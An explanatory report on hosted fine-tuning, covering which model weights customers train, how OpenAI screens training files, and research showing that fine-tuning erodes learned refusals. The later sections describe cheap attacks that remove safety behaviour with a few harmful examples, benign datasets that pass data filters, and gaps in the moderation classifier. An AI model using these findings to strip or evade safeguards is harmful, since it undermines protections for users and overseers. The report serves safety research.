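# Hosted fine-tuning services: whether customers train the RLHF-aligned model, and how providers filter training data

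## How a hosted fine-tuning service works and where safety behaviour sits

Hosted fine-tuning is a service in which an AI company trains one of its language models further on a customer's data and then runs the resulting model for that customer. The customer uploads a file of examples and receives a model name to use when sending prompts. The weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model answers, stay on the provider's machines. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have all offered such a service. Customers mostly want it for narrow jobs, such as sorting text into categories or producing output in a fixed format. Fine-tuning can also make each request cheaper and faster, because a model that has learned a task from many examples needs shorter prompts, according to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*.

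Most models offered for fine-tuning have learned in training to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. A customer's fine-tuning job trains the model further. Whether the model still refuses those requests afterwards depends on what the refusal behaviour consists of and where it is located.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model is first trained to predict text. The result, called a pretrained model, continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with an answer or with more similar questions. It has not been trained to follow instructions or to refuse them.

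*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned the pretrained model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using a dataset of about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a separate reward model that predicts which answer a person would prefer. Finally, InstructGPT answered prompts from a set of about 31,000, and OpenAI used reinforcement learning to adjust its weights toward answers with a high predicted preference. The ranking and reinforcement steps together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Here, an aligned model means one that has been through instruction training and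 RLHF, or something similar.

InstructGPT has the same architecture as GPT-3 and differs only in the values of its weights. Yet the contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. By their judgement, training on a few tens of thousands of prompts changed behaviour enough to outweigh a hundredfold difference in size. This matters for hosted fine-tuning because a customer's training job is the same kind of operation as the imitation step, run on the customer's examples.

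Models learn to refuse during this later training. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) defines a refusal as a response in which a model declines an instruction or fails to carry it out fully. It distinguishes refusals where the model cannot do the task, as when a question has no answer, from those where it can but should not. Only the second kind is a safety matter. The contents of companies' own refusal datasets are largely unknown because, as the paper points out, most are proprietary. Public datasets give some idea of what refusal data look like. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) drew 256 examples from one public safety-training dataset and found that most of the refusals in it open by declining and then give a reason.

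OpenAI has since moved away from plain refusals. According to Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, the models behind ChatGPT traditionally learned either to comply fully or to refuse outright. This made them sensitive to wording. OpenAI's o3 fully answered a technical question about pyrotechnics when it was worded neutrally, but refused when the same question sounded more suspicious. For GPT-5, OpenAI instead scored each answer for safety and helpfulness, both between 0 and 1, and used the product as the reward. A clearly unsafe answer gets zero reward however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little, so the model learns to give the harmless part of an answer or suggest an alternative. Counting such a model's refusals therefore measures only part of the safety behaviour that a customer's training might alter.

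The model computes its refusals inside the network. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals by the patterns they leave in the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates while processing a prompt. Different kinds of refusal corresponded to different directions in the space of activations, and safety refusals were closer to one another than to refusals made because the model lacks an ability. These findings don't point to a separate component that a provider could lock while the customer trains the rest of the model.

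A use-time filter is a separate system from the model, often a classifier. It checks prompts before they reach the model or answers before they reach the user, and blocks those it classifies as harmful. The customer's training does not change the filter, which works just as well with a model that never refuses. A blocked prompt is easy to confuse with a refusal because both leave the user without an answer. Testing a fine-tuned model through the provider's interface therefore measures the weights and the filter together, unless the interface shows which one stopped the request.

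### One job, from upload to use

A provider can intervene at four successive points in an ordinary fine-tuning job: in the training data, in the training process, on the finished model, and while the model is in use.

OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service and has closed it to new customers, but its guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, still documents each step. The customer prepares a JSONL file, a text file in which each line is one training example. Each example is a short conversation with every message labelled by role. It contains the user's question, the assistant's desired reply and often a system message, which is a standing instruction about how the assistant should behave. Microsoft's example is a factual but sarcastic chatbot that answers questions about Antarctica and the largest planet. In longer conversations, the customer can exclude individual assistant messages from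 training. Google Cloud's *Prepare supervised fine-tuning data for Gemini models* describes much the same information under different field names.

OpenAI and Microsoft require at least 10 examples in a training file and suggest starting with 50, while Google Cloud suggests 100. Microsoft warns that 10 examples will barely change the model's responses and that good results usually take hundreds or thousands.

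Once the customer has uploaded the file, the provider can run a data filter over it, an automatic check for harmful content before any training starts. The customer then creates the job by naming the file, the starting model and a training method. OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job*, the reference page for this command, offers a choice of methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on prompts paired with the desired answers. Each step makes the words of the desired answer a little more probable, given the prompt.
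- Preference fine-tuning, in the form called direct preference optimisation (DPO), shows the model a better and a worse answer to the same prompt and trains it toward the better one.
- Reinforcement fine-tuning has the model write its own answers, which a grader then scores, and trains it toward high scores. The customer defines the grader, which can be a simple text comparison, a short program or another language model.

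Supervised fine-tuning optimises only for the examples in the customer's file. If the file consists of questions about the weather, training rewards good answers about the weather, and any change to the model's refusals is a side effect. Preference fine-tuning also penalises drift from a reference model, normally the one that training started from, but the customer controls the strength of that penalty. The customer does this through the "beta" setting, which can be anything above 0 and up to 2, with higher values holding the new model closer to the reference. OpenAI's limits on training, such as a maximum of 50 passes through the data, are generous, and it presents them as ordinary tuning settings, not as safety measures.

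Training takes minutes or hours. In OpenAI's sample job, 10 passes over a tiny file took about fifteen minutes with GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest GPT-4.1 model. After each full pass, or epoch, the service saves a checkpoint, a working copy of the model at that point, and the customer can use the last three. The service keeps checkpoints because a model sometimes performs best early on, before it begins to memorise its examples. They also matter for safety, because testing only the final version would leave the earlier usable ones unexamined.

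The provider can test the fine-tuned model before the customer uses it. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a post-training safety test, and Microsoft runs one by simulating conversations with the model. Both companies withhold a model that produces too much harmful content. A model that passes gets an identifier. At OpenAI, this starts with "ft:" and the name of the starting model, and the customer uses it in requests in place of an ordinary model's name. At Microsoft, the customer must also deploy the model and pay by the hour to keep it running. Each request goes to the provider's servers, where a use-time filter can examine it.

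### What an adapter changes

Training every weight of a large model for every customer would be expensive, and so would storing the results. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way that many services now use. A layer of the network stores its weights in a matrix W and multiplies its input by that matrix. Full fine-tuning changes the entries of W. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves W as it is and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The layer then computes with

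W + BA

in place of W. The pair B and A is the adapter.

The saving comes from how thin B and A are. If W has 4096 rows and 4096 columns, it has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, B has 4096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4096 columns. Each holds 32,768 weights, so the adapter has 65,536, or one for every 256 in W. In general, an adapter of rank r needs r times the sum of the matrix's input and output sizes. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives this count for the same rank and a similar matrix. Hu and colleagues adapted only some of the matrices in GPT-3, at rank 4, and cut the size of a saved model from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. By their arithmetic, a hundred customised versions of GPT-3 would take up about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes, because they all share one copy of the original.

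Microsoft says it fine-tunes with LoRA. An unofficial copy of Google's *About supervised fine-tuning for Gemini models* lists adapter sizes of 1, 2, 4 and 8 for two Gemini 2.0 models, where "size" presumably means the rank. OpenAI says only that it uses the customer's data to update the model's weights, without specifying the method.

A customer who trains a LoRA adapter starts from exactly the model the adapter is attached to. LoRA adds the product of two matrices, BA, to the model's weights W. B starts out filled with zeros, so BA is zero and W + BA equals W. If the model is aligned, all of its refusals are present when training begins.

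Training an adapter can change a model's safety behaviour even though W stays frozen. The provider can get the original model back by removing the adapter, but the customer's prompts run through W + BA, and nothing in the method keeps BA from changing the computations that produce a refusal. *LoRA Without Regret*, by Thinking Machines, an AI company that runs a training service called Tinker, reports that LoRA can match full fine-tuning on datasets of the size typical for post-training, provided that the user gets a few details right. For reinforcement learning, it finds the two equivalent even at small ranks. Models learn to refuse during post-training, so an adapter very likely has enough capacity to undo much of that training.

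Researchers disagree about how interchangeable LoRA and full fine-tuning are. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) compared the models' weight matrices and found that the two methods leave them with very different structures. Two models can therefore score alike on the customer's task and still differ elsewhere, perhaps in their refusals, though comparing matrices cannot show which method does better there.

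### Two meanings of "base model"

The terms for models in these services' documentation can mislead. Researchers usually use "base model" to mean a pretrained model, and OpenAI sometimes does too. On its page for *davinci-002*, a replacement for its GPT-3 models, it writes that GPT base models "are not trained with instruction following". In OpenAI's fine-tuning guide, however, the base model is whatever model the customer chooses to fine-tune, including one the customer has already fine-tuned. Microsoft likewise describes selecting "an already fine-tuned model as a base model". Google Cloud refers to Gemini as a "pre-trained model" when describing how to fine-tune it. The unambiguous terms are "pretrained model" for one that has only learned to predict text and "starting model" for whatever model a job begins from.

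The confusion matters in practice because some services offer both kinds of model. OpenAI lists davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo as options for the same command field, but only gpt-3.5-turbo is an aligned chat model. Thinking Machines' *Model Lineup* uses "Base" in the researchers' sense and recommends those models only for research or for customers who do all the post-training themselves. It recommends that everyone else start from a model that has already been post-trained.

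Whether customers train "the RLHF model" therefore involves three questions: which weights a job starts from, how much refusal behaviour remains after training, and what the filters catch. The provider's list of models usually answers the first. The second requires an experiment, because starting from aligned weights doesn't guarantee that the final weights are aligned. The third is separate because a filter can succeed or fail whether or not the model itself refuses. For example, one customer might train a pretrained model that has no refusal behaviour and run it behind a strict use-time filter. Another might start from a fully aligned model, remove much of its refusal behaviour by training on a harmless-looking file, and pass every check.

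## 2021 to 2023: from models without RLHF to the aligned chat model

### Customers could train GPT-3 but not InstructGPT

In 2021 OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-3 to every developer with access to its API. The four GPT-3 models, from smallest to largest, were ada, babbage, curie and davinci. Customers could train the three smaller models on their own but had to request davinci through a form, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning Beta Release*, a post on its developer forum. OpenAI charged customers to use the finished model but not to train it. By December any API customer could start a fine-tuning job with a single command, according to OpenAI's *Customizing GPT‑3 for your application* (2021).

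All four were pretrained models. In the forum thread, OpenAI explained that every job would "start with a base model" and that customers could not yet train a fine-tuned model a second time. *OpenAI 双语文档参考 Fine-tuning 微调*, a bilingual repost of OpenAI's later guide, lists ada, babbage, curie and davinci as the only trainable models and describes them as lacking "any instruction following training", unlike text-davinci-003. So OpenAI kept this restriction even after it began to offer a GPT-3 model trained with RLHF. Apidog's *Create fine-tune*, a copy of the reference page for the training command, also lists fine-tuned models that the customer had made after 21 April 2022. Such a model had itself been trained from one of the same four, so training it again gave no access to aligned weights either.

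The names are confusingly similar. Davinci, davinci-002, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 are four different models.

| Model | Training before the customer's job | Open to fine-tuning? |
|---|---|---|
| ada, babbage, curie, davinci | Text prediction only | Yes, from 2021 |
| text-davinci-002 | Text prediction, then imitation of good answers | No |
| text-davinci-003 | Text prediction, then instruction training with RLHF | No |
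| babbage-002, davinci-002 | Text prediction only | Yes, from August 2023 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Text prediction, then training as an aligned chat model | Yes, from August 2023 |

Text-davinci-002 followed instructions without RLHF in the strict sense. As Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* explains, OpenAI trained it to imitate answers that people had written and model answers that people had rated highly. Only text-davinci-003 went through reinforcement learning against a reward model. (Scale AI shortens the two names to davinci-002 and davinci-003, and OpenAI later gave the name davinci-002 to a pretrained model.)

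A fine-tuned davinci therefore lacked the training that OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that this training used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining. But it made the model follow instructions much better, invent facts less often and produce slightly less toxic text. When a company trained davinci to answer support questions, the model's only training in how to behave like an assistant came from the company's own file.

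The difference in refusals was smaller than this suggests, because InstructGPT did not refuse reliably either. OpenAI warned that training a model to follow instructions might make it easier to misuse, since it would also follow harmful ones, and called reliable refusal an open research problem. It also measured how often the models produced sexual or violent content, denigrated a protected group or encouraged abuse in response to ordinary customer prompts. The rates were low for both models, and InstructGPT was not significantly better than GPT-3. In early 2022, a customer who trained davinci instead of using InstructGPT lost helpfulness and some truthfulness, but not much refusal behaviour.

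A pretrained model was often good enough for narrow jobs such as classification and summarisation, which rarely call for refusals. OpenAI reported that Keeper Tax, which looks for tax write-offs in bank transactions, added about 500 training examples a week and raised its model's accuracy from 85% to 93%. Viable, which summarises customer feedback, raised its accuracy from 66% to 90%. OpenAI found that fewer than 100 examples could help and that each doubling of the data tended to improve quality by about the same amount.

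### Safeguards around a model that did not refuse

The trainable models had not been trained to refuse requests, so OpenAI's safeguards applied to how customers used them. When OpenAI dropped the API's waiting list in November 2021, it said that it reviewed applications before they went live, monitored them for misuse and gave developers a free content filter (OpenAI, 2021). It also barred customers from knowingly generating nine kinds of content: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, adult content, political campaigning, spam, deception and malware. It said it banned adult content because its system could not yet reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones.

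The review dealt mainly with what an application was for. OpenAI kept lists of uses that it almost always approved and uses that it did not allow. In the fine-tuning beta, it asked customers to get in touch before they put a trained model into production, so that it could discuss safety and collect feedback. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) shows that from 25 October 2022, developers no longer had to wait for approval if they followed the rules. From 9 November 2022, they no longer had to register their applications, and OpenAI relied on automated and manual monitoring instead.

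The content filter worked at use time, and developers had to apply it themselves. It gave each text one of three labels, which *Getting Started with the OpenAI API and Node.js/JavaScript*, a tutorial on the developer forum, lists as 0 for safe, 1 for sensitive topics such as religion or politics, and 2 for unsafe. In *Other languages and unsafe completions*, Cosmin reported that the system had flagged harmless Romanian text, and the reply quoted OpenAI's advice not to show end users anything labelled 2. Developers who ignored this recommendation received the model's text unfiltered. OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* reminded users that this was "the raw model", whose biased or negative responses OpenAI did not filter out. The filter also made some mistakes by design, because OpenAI had built it to err on the side of caution, as it explained to Giada in *How does the content filter work?*

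In a forum reply in *Beyond Few Shot Learning*, someone apparently on OpenAI's staff advised developers to use the same filter for fine-tuned models. The writer conceded that nobody could tell whether toxic text came from the customer's training or would have appeared anyway. This did not matter much when customers started from a pretrained model, because it had no refusals for training to remove. It became a serious gap once customers could train an aligned model.

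Neither of OpenAI's two fine-tuning announcements from 2021 mentions a check on the training file. A post-training safety test also seems unlikely, since OpenAI told customers their model would be available "immediately" after training.

### The launch of August 2023

By July 2023, the chat interface accounted for 97% of the use of GPT models through the API, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability*. But customers could still fine-tune only the original GPT-3 models, which OpenAI planned to switch off on 4 January 2024. OpenAI said it was working on "safely enabling" fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and promised early access to customers who had fine-tuned the older models.

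Fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo followed in August 2023. OpenAI recommended it for making the model follow instructions more closely, keep to a fixed format or adopt a company's tone. Early testers had shortened their prompts by up to 90% by training the instructions into the model. Training cost $0.008 per thousand tokens (word fragments), so three passes over a file of 100,000 tokens cost $2.40. OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) reports that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models by April 2024.

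In the announcement's two-sentence section on safety, OpenAI wrote that it wanted to "preserve the default model's safety features through the fine-tuning process", so it ran training data through its Moderation API and a second system powered by GPT-4. Its 2021 announcements had not mentioned filtering training data. OpenAI did not say how many flagged examples would stop a fine-tuning job, or whether anyone tested the finished model.

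Customers could still choose a pretrained model. In the same announcement, OpenAI released babbage-002 and davinci-002 as replacements for the four original GPT-3 models and made both trainable. OpenAI ended new training on them on 28 October 2024. Fine-tuning for GPT-4, which OpenAI had promised for autumn 2023, came later and under restricted access. SK Telecom, a Korean phone company with more than 30 million subscribers, trained GPT-4 with OpenAI's staff over several weeks, working far more closely with the provider than a customer who uploads a file and pays $2.40.

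### How the Moderation API's classifier works

The Moderation API is a free service that scores text for several kinds of undesired content. OpenAI introduced it in August 2022 as a faster and more accurate tool than developers previously had. At first it covered sexual, hateful and violent content and the promotion of self-harm, and its purpose was to check what applications sent and received. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built it and already mentions filtering training datasets as a possible use.

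The designers first defined five main categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment) and divided some of them by severity. For example, medical text about sex is acceptable, erotic text is undesired, and sexual content involving minors forms its own category. The classifier predicts eight labels: the five main categories and the three most severe subcategories (sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and extremely graphic violence). OpenAI was still improving the harassment label, so it held that label back at first.

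OpenAI built the classifier from a small GPT model that had already learned from a large body of text. It replaced the model's final layer, which gives a probability for every possible next token, with eight small networks called heads, one for each label. Each head reduces the model's internal summary of the text to 256 numbers and then to a single score. The scores are independent, so one text can count as both hateful and violent. OpenAI then trained the model on labelled examples.

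Finding those examples was the hard part, since most of what people send to the API is harmless. Only 0.04% of sampled prompts involved self-harm, and 0.017% contained hateful threats. OpenAI therefore used the current version of the classifier to select texts for people to label next. Some were chosen at random, some had high scores, and some had scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. In one experiment, Markov and colleagues repeated this for three rounds, each time scoring 500,000 real samples and sending about 2,000 to be labelled. About 40% of the selected texts were undesired in some way, compared with 3.4% of texts chosen at random.

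Some categories were so rare that OpenAI had GPT-3 write additional examples. OpenAI also added examples to correct false associations. An early version of the classifier rated the bare words "black women." as hateful with high confidence, because such words appeared so often in hateful training texts. OpenAI used templates to create about 69,000 sentences that aimed the same insult sometimes at a group of people and sometimes at an object such as a blanket, to teach the classifier that neither the insult nor the name of the group is hateful by itself. The classifier's score for detecting hate rose from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect.

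That scale is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are actually undesired, and recall is the share of undesired texts that the classifier flags. Lowering the threshold for a flag usually raises recall and lowers precision, and the area summarises this trade-off over all thresholds. On a public test set labelled by OpenAI's definitions, the finished classifier reached 0.97 for sexual content, 0.80 for hate and 0.74 for violence, but only 0.62 for harassment and 0.61 for extremely graphic violence. A provider that screens training files with it will therefore get quite different error rates for different kinds of content.

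Markov and colleagues also report weaknesses in the classifier. Only about 5% of its training texts were in languages other than English, and they had not rigorously tested it on those languages. It performed poorly on misspelled words. It did best on data labelled by its own definitions, and did worse than a competing product, Perspective API, on most of the data labelled by Perspective's makers. This last result matters for fine-tuning because the classifier was trained on everyday API traffic, not on training files. OpenAI has since replaced it with newer models, and OpenAI's *Moderation* describes a current one that also accepts images.

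### What a GPT-4 judge adds

The classifier's categories leave out much of what OpenAI prohibits. OpenAI's 2021 list of banned content included deception and malware, but none of the eight labels covers them. A training example in which the assistant politely writes a fraudulent letter may contain nothing sexual, hateful or violent, so a classifier trained only on those categories is unlikely to flag it. If a customer's file contained many such examples, the model would learn to comply with requests it had previously refused.

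A language model used as a judge can cover such cases because it follows written instructions. The provider describes what is unsafe and asks the model whether a training example fits that description. To add a category, the provider changes the instructions, whereas a classifier would need hundreds or thousands of newly labelled texts and retraining.

A judge can also assess the question and answer in a training example together. If the user asks how to hurt someone and the assistant declines, a content classifier may well give the example a high score for violence. But the provider should want to keep the example because it teaches refusal, and a judge can identify it as such. A judge can likewise distinguish a customer training a model to detect hate speech, whose file necessarily contains a lot of it, from one training a model to write it.

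OpenAI has not explained how far its GPT-4 system did any of this. The launch announcement says only that the system looked for training data that conflicted with OpenAI's safety standards, and gives neither the instructions nor an error rate. Judging every example with GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's most capable model, takes far more computation than running a small classifier, and the verdicts depend on how well the instructions are worded.

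Both parts of the filter check the training data for harmful content. This preserves the model's safety features only if fine-tuning on harmless data doesn't weaken refusals, but researchers showed within months that it can.

### Which weights the customer's job started from

Customers who selected gpt-3.5-turbo for fine-tuning could not see which weights OpenAI loaded. OpenAI might have started from the pretrained model behind GPT-3.5 Turbo, as it had with GPT-3, or from the same aligned chat model that everyone else was using. It might also have kept a separate copy of the chat model with weakened refusals, perhaps because refusals would interfere with customers' legitimate jobs.

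OpenAI's wording is strong evidence that customers fine-tuned the aligned chat model rather than a pretrained one. OpenAI said it wanted to preserve the safety features of "the default model", which most naturally means the ordinary GPT-3.5 Turbo, and fine-tuning can only preserve safety features the model already has. The data filter alone is weak evidence, since a provider might also screen training data for a pretrained model. But OpenAI also used the word "base" for pretrained models and not for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In July 2023 it told customers with older fine-tuned models that they could retrain on "the new base GPT-3 models" or on newer ones such as gpt-3.5-turbo, and in August it offered babbage-002 and davinci-002 under a separate heading.

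OpenAI's description of fine-tuning also suggests that customers were training the aligned chat model. It said fine-tuning could make the model follow instructions better or always answer in German, which makes sense for a model that already holds conversations. The small size of the files customers could use is weaker evidence. A few dozen examples could hardly have turned a pretrained model into a general assistant, since InstructGPT had needed thousands, but they could have taught it a narrow task, as Keeper Tax and others had shown with GPT-3.

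Customers entered the same model name to train GPT-3.5 Turbo as to use it, which also suggests that they were training the aligned model. OpenAI later used dated names, which identify the exact version. In OpenAI's *How to fine-tune chat models*, the customer picks "gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18" from a menu of starting models, and OpenAI lists "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14" as a model that customers can train. Each dated name refers to a snapshot, which OpenAI describes as a way to lock in one version of a model so that its behaviour stays consistent. That description would be misleading if a training job started from different weights under the same dated name.

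Still, the provider decides which weights a model name refers to, and OpenAI has at times changed this. When it retired the original GPT-3 models, it announced that requests for "davinci" would automatically go to davinci-002, a different model. According to a footnote in OpenAI's announcement, the InstructGPT models it sold in early 2022 were also trained by a slightly different method from those in its research paper. OpenAI disclosed both differences but has disclosed no such difference for fine-tuning, which makes a hidden substitution less likely but doesn't rule it out.

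The model's behaviour provides a more direct test. A pretrained model fine-tuned on harmless examples, such as product descriptions, has not been trained to decline harmful requests, so it should rarely refuse them the way a chat model does. Researchers who tested fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo from late 2023 on found that ordinary training data reduced refusals but did not eliminate them. The remaining refusals did not come from the customer's data, which is strong evidence that the starting model had not only been pretrained.

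It is much less useful for telling the aligned model from a weakened copy. If a fine-tuned model refuses less often than GPT-3.5 Turbo, the customer's training may have weakened its refusals, or they may have been weaker from the start. The best available control is a fine-tuning job that teaches the model almost nothing, such as one pass over ten harmless examples. If the resulting model refused as often as the ordinary one, that would rule out a markedly weakened copy. If it refused much less, both explanations would remain possible, because even very little training might weaken refusals.

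The evidence strongly suggests that fine-tuning starts from an aligned model rather than a pretrained one. The evidence that it starts from the ordinary aligned model rather than a weakened copy is weaker. It is mainly that a weakened copy would contradict OpenAI's stated aim and that no OpenAI document mentions one.

Outsiders cannot settle the matter without the weights, which they could compare directly. They have to compare the models' answers instead, which vary from one attempt to the next and can hide a small difference. In July 2023 they also lacked the probabilities that a chat model assigned to its words, because OpenAI still counted these among the features missing from its chat interface. They also cannot tell whether OpenAI mixed its own safety examples into customers' training jobs, which would preserve refusals better than the starting weights alone would.

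Observers wrongly concluded that text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model and attributed some of its odd behaviour to RLHF, until OpenAI revealed that it had used only supervised training. *Update to mysteries of mode collapse* acknowledges that its writer had treated an attractive hypothesis as an established fact. The model did behave as observers had described, but a different training method could also produce that behaviour.

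## Late 2023 and 2024: what ordinary training data does to refusals

When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023, it screened customers' training files for harmful content. Two months later, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) showed that training on a file with no harmful content could also weaken the model's refusals.

### Training on harmless instructions

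The researchers fine-tuned two aligned models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat. They could train GPT-3.5 Turbo only through OpenAI's service, where they controlled one setting, the number of passes through the data. Llama-2-7b-Chat is an open-weight model, meaning that Meta has published its weights, so they trained it themselves, following Meta's official recipe and updating all the weights.

The researchers used public datasets that developers commonly train on to make models more helpful. Alpaca, from Stanford, and Dolly, from Databricks, pair general instructions with answers. LLaVA-Instruct pairs questions about images with answers, and the researchers used it only with Llama, to which they attached an image encoder. Each job made a single pass through one dataset.

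To measure the effect, they wrote and collected 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that OpenAI's policy prohibits, such as malware, fraud and invasion of privacy. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, giving its reasoning before the score. Its prompt contained the provider's usage policy, the instruction, the model's answer and a set of scoring rules. A score of 1 meant the model declined or changed the subject, and 5 meant it did everything the user asked. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

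| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The "before" rates for the same model differ because the researchers used each dataset's own system prompt both before and after training. In the first row, GPT-3.5 Turbo fully complied with about 18 of the 330 instructions before training and about 105 after.

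The Llama results are also relevant to which weights OpenAI loads for a customer's job. The researchers loaded Llama's aligned weights themselves, and fine-tuning still reduced refusals. The drop in GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals could therefore have happened even if OpenAI loaded the aligned weights, although it doesn't rule out a weakened copy.

The damage varied by category, and malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were consistently among the weaker ones, in both models and with every dataset. None of the eight labels in OpenAI's original moderation classifier covers these four. When Qi and colleagues ran the Moderation API over the answers of the Alpaca-trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, it flagged 1.8% of them, while GPT-4 gave 31.8% the worst score. A provider that relied on that classifier to filter answers at use time would have let nearly all of these through. The researchers also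 used a cruder measure, the share of answers with no stock refusal phrase, which rose from 11.2% to 44.6%. The three methods give very different levels, but all show an increase.

Training for longer did not weaken refusals further. With Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers was 31.8% after one pass through the data, 27.3% after three and 23.0% after five. The paper suggests that the model had begun to overfit, which would make it worse at answering all questions, including harmful ones. With Llama, larger updates (from a higher learning rate or smaller batches of examples) generally weakened refusals more. In a hosted service, the provider chooses these settings or at least their defaults, so the effect on refusals depends partly on decisions the customer doesn't see.

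The same paper reports that fine-tuning on 10 deliberately harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, was enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with most harmful requests. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, report a 95% success rate against GPT-4 with 340 examples. Both results are now dated, since they apply to models from 2023 and the checks OpenAI had in place then. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their findings before publishing them.

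The result with harmless data is harder for data filters to address than the result with harmful data. A better classifier or judge might catch harmful examples, but an Alpaca example that asks for a list of healthy snacks contains nothing harmful to catch. A provider that rejected such examples would be rejecting ordinary customer data.

### Why the first few words matter

In 2023 the researchers could offer only general explanations: the model might forget some of its earlier training, or training for helpfulness might conflict with training for harmlessness. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave a more specific explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argue that alignment training mostly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer and leaves the rest of the model's predictions much as they were after pretraining.

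Refusals tend to start alike. On the same 330 instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The pretrained version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but this fell to 2.1% when the researchers started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the model continue. For the pretrained version of Google's Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both models had learned from pretraining that, in ordinary text, someone who writes those words seldom goes on to do what was asked. Alignment training can therefore make a model look safe on this kind of test just by making such an opening likely.

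These figures also give a rough sense of how much alignment survives a customer's job. Llama-2-7b-Chat complied with 16.1% of the instructions after training on Alpaca, far more than before but well short of the pretrained model's 68.6%. (The two papers used slightly different judges and settings, so the comparison is loose.)

To check whether alignment training really does take the shortcut, the researchers measured how far the aligned and pretrained models differ at each point in an answer. Their measure is the per-token Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. At position k of an answer, both models receive the same prompt and the same k − 1 preceding tokens, and each assigns a probability to every possible next token w. If the first model's probabilities are p(w) and the second's are q(w), the divergence at that position is

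D = Σ p(w) · ln( p(w) / q(w) ),

summed over all tokens w. It is zero when the models agree exactly, and it becomes large when the first model expects tokens that the second considers unlikely.

The researchers took the 330 harmful instructions, each with a prewritten harmful answer, and compared the aligned and pretrained models' next-token predictions at every position in those answers. For both Llama and Gemma, the predictions diverged far more over the first few tokens than later on. So once a harmful answer is under way, the aligned model predicts much the same next word as a model with no safety training.

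The usual training methods rarely teach a model anything beyond opening with a refusal. People don't write example answers that start to explain a crime and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded for answers it generates itself. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening, so it gets little training in recovering from one.

A small example with invented numbers shows what happens when the opening shifts. Suppose a user asks for something harmful and the answer can start in only two ways: with "I", which leads to "I cannot fulfil your request", or with "Here", which leads to "Here is how". The aligned model gives "I" a probability of 0.98 and "Here" a probability of 0.02. A customer then trains the model on harmless data, and the probabilities become 0.70 and 0.30. Taking the fine-tuned model as p and the aligned model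 as q, the divergence at the first token is

0.70 · ln(0.70 / 0.98) + 0.30 · ln(0.30 / 0.02) = −0.236 + 0.812 ≈ 0.58.

Training has changed the probabilities very little later in the answer. At the tenth token of an answer that began with "Here", the most likely word had a probability of 0.88 and now has 0.90, with the rest on a single alternative. The divergence there is about 0.002, nearly 300 times smaller than at the first token. Yet if nine in ten answers that begin with "Here" are harmful, and none that begin with "I" are, the share of harmful answers has risen from 1.8% to 27%. The training did not need to teach the model anything about crime, because the model could already produce the harmful continuation but was unlikely to choose the first word that led to it.

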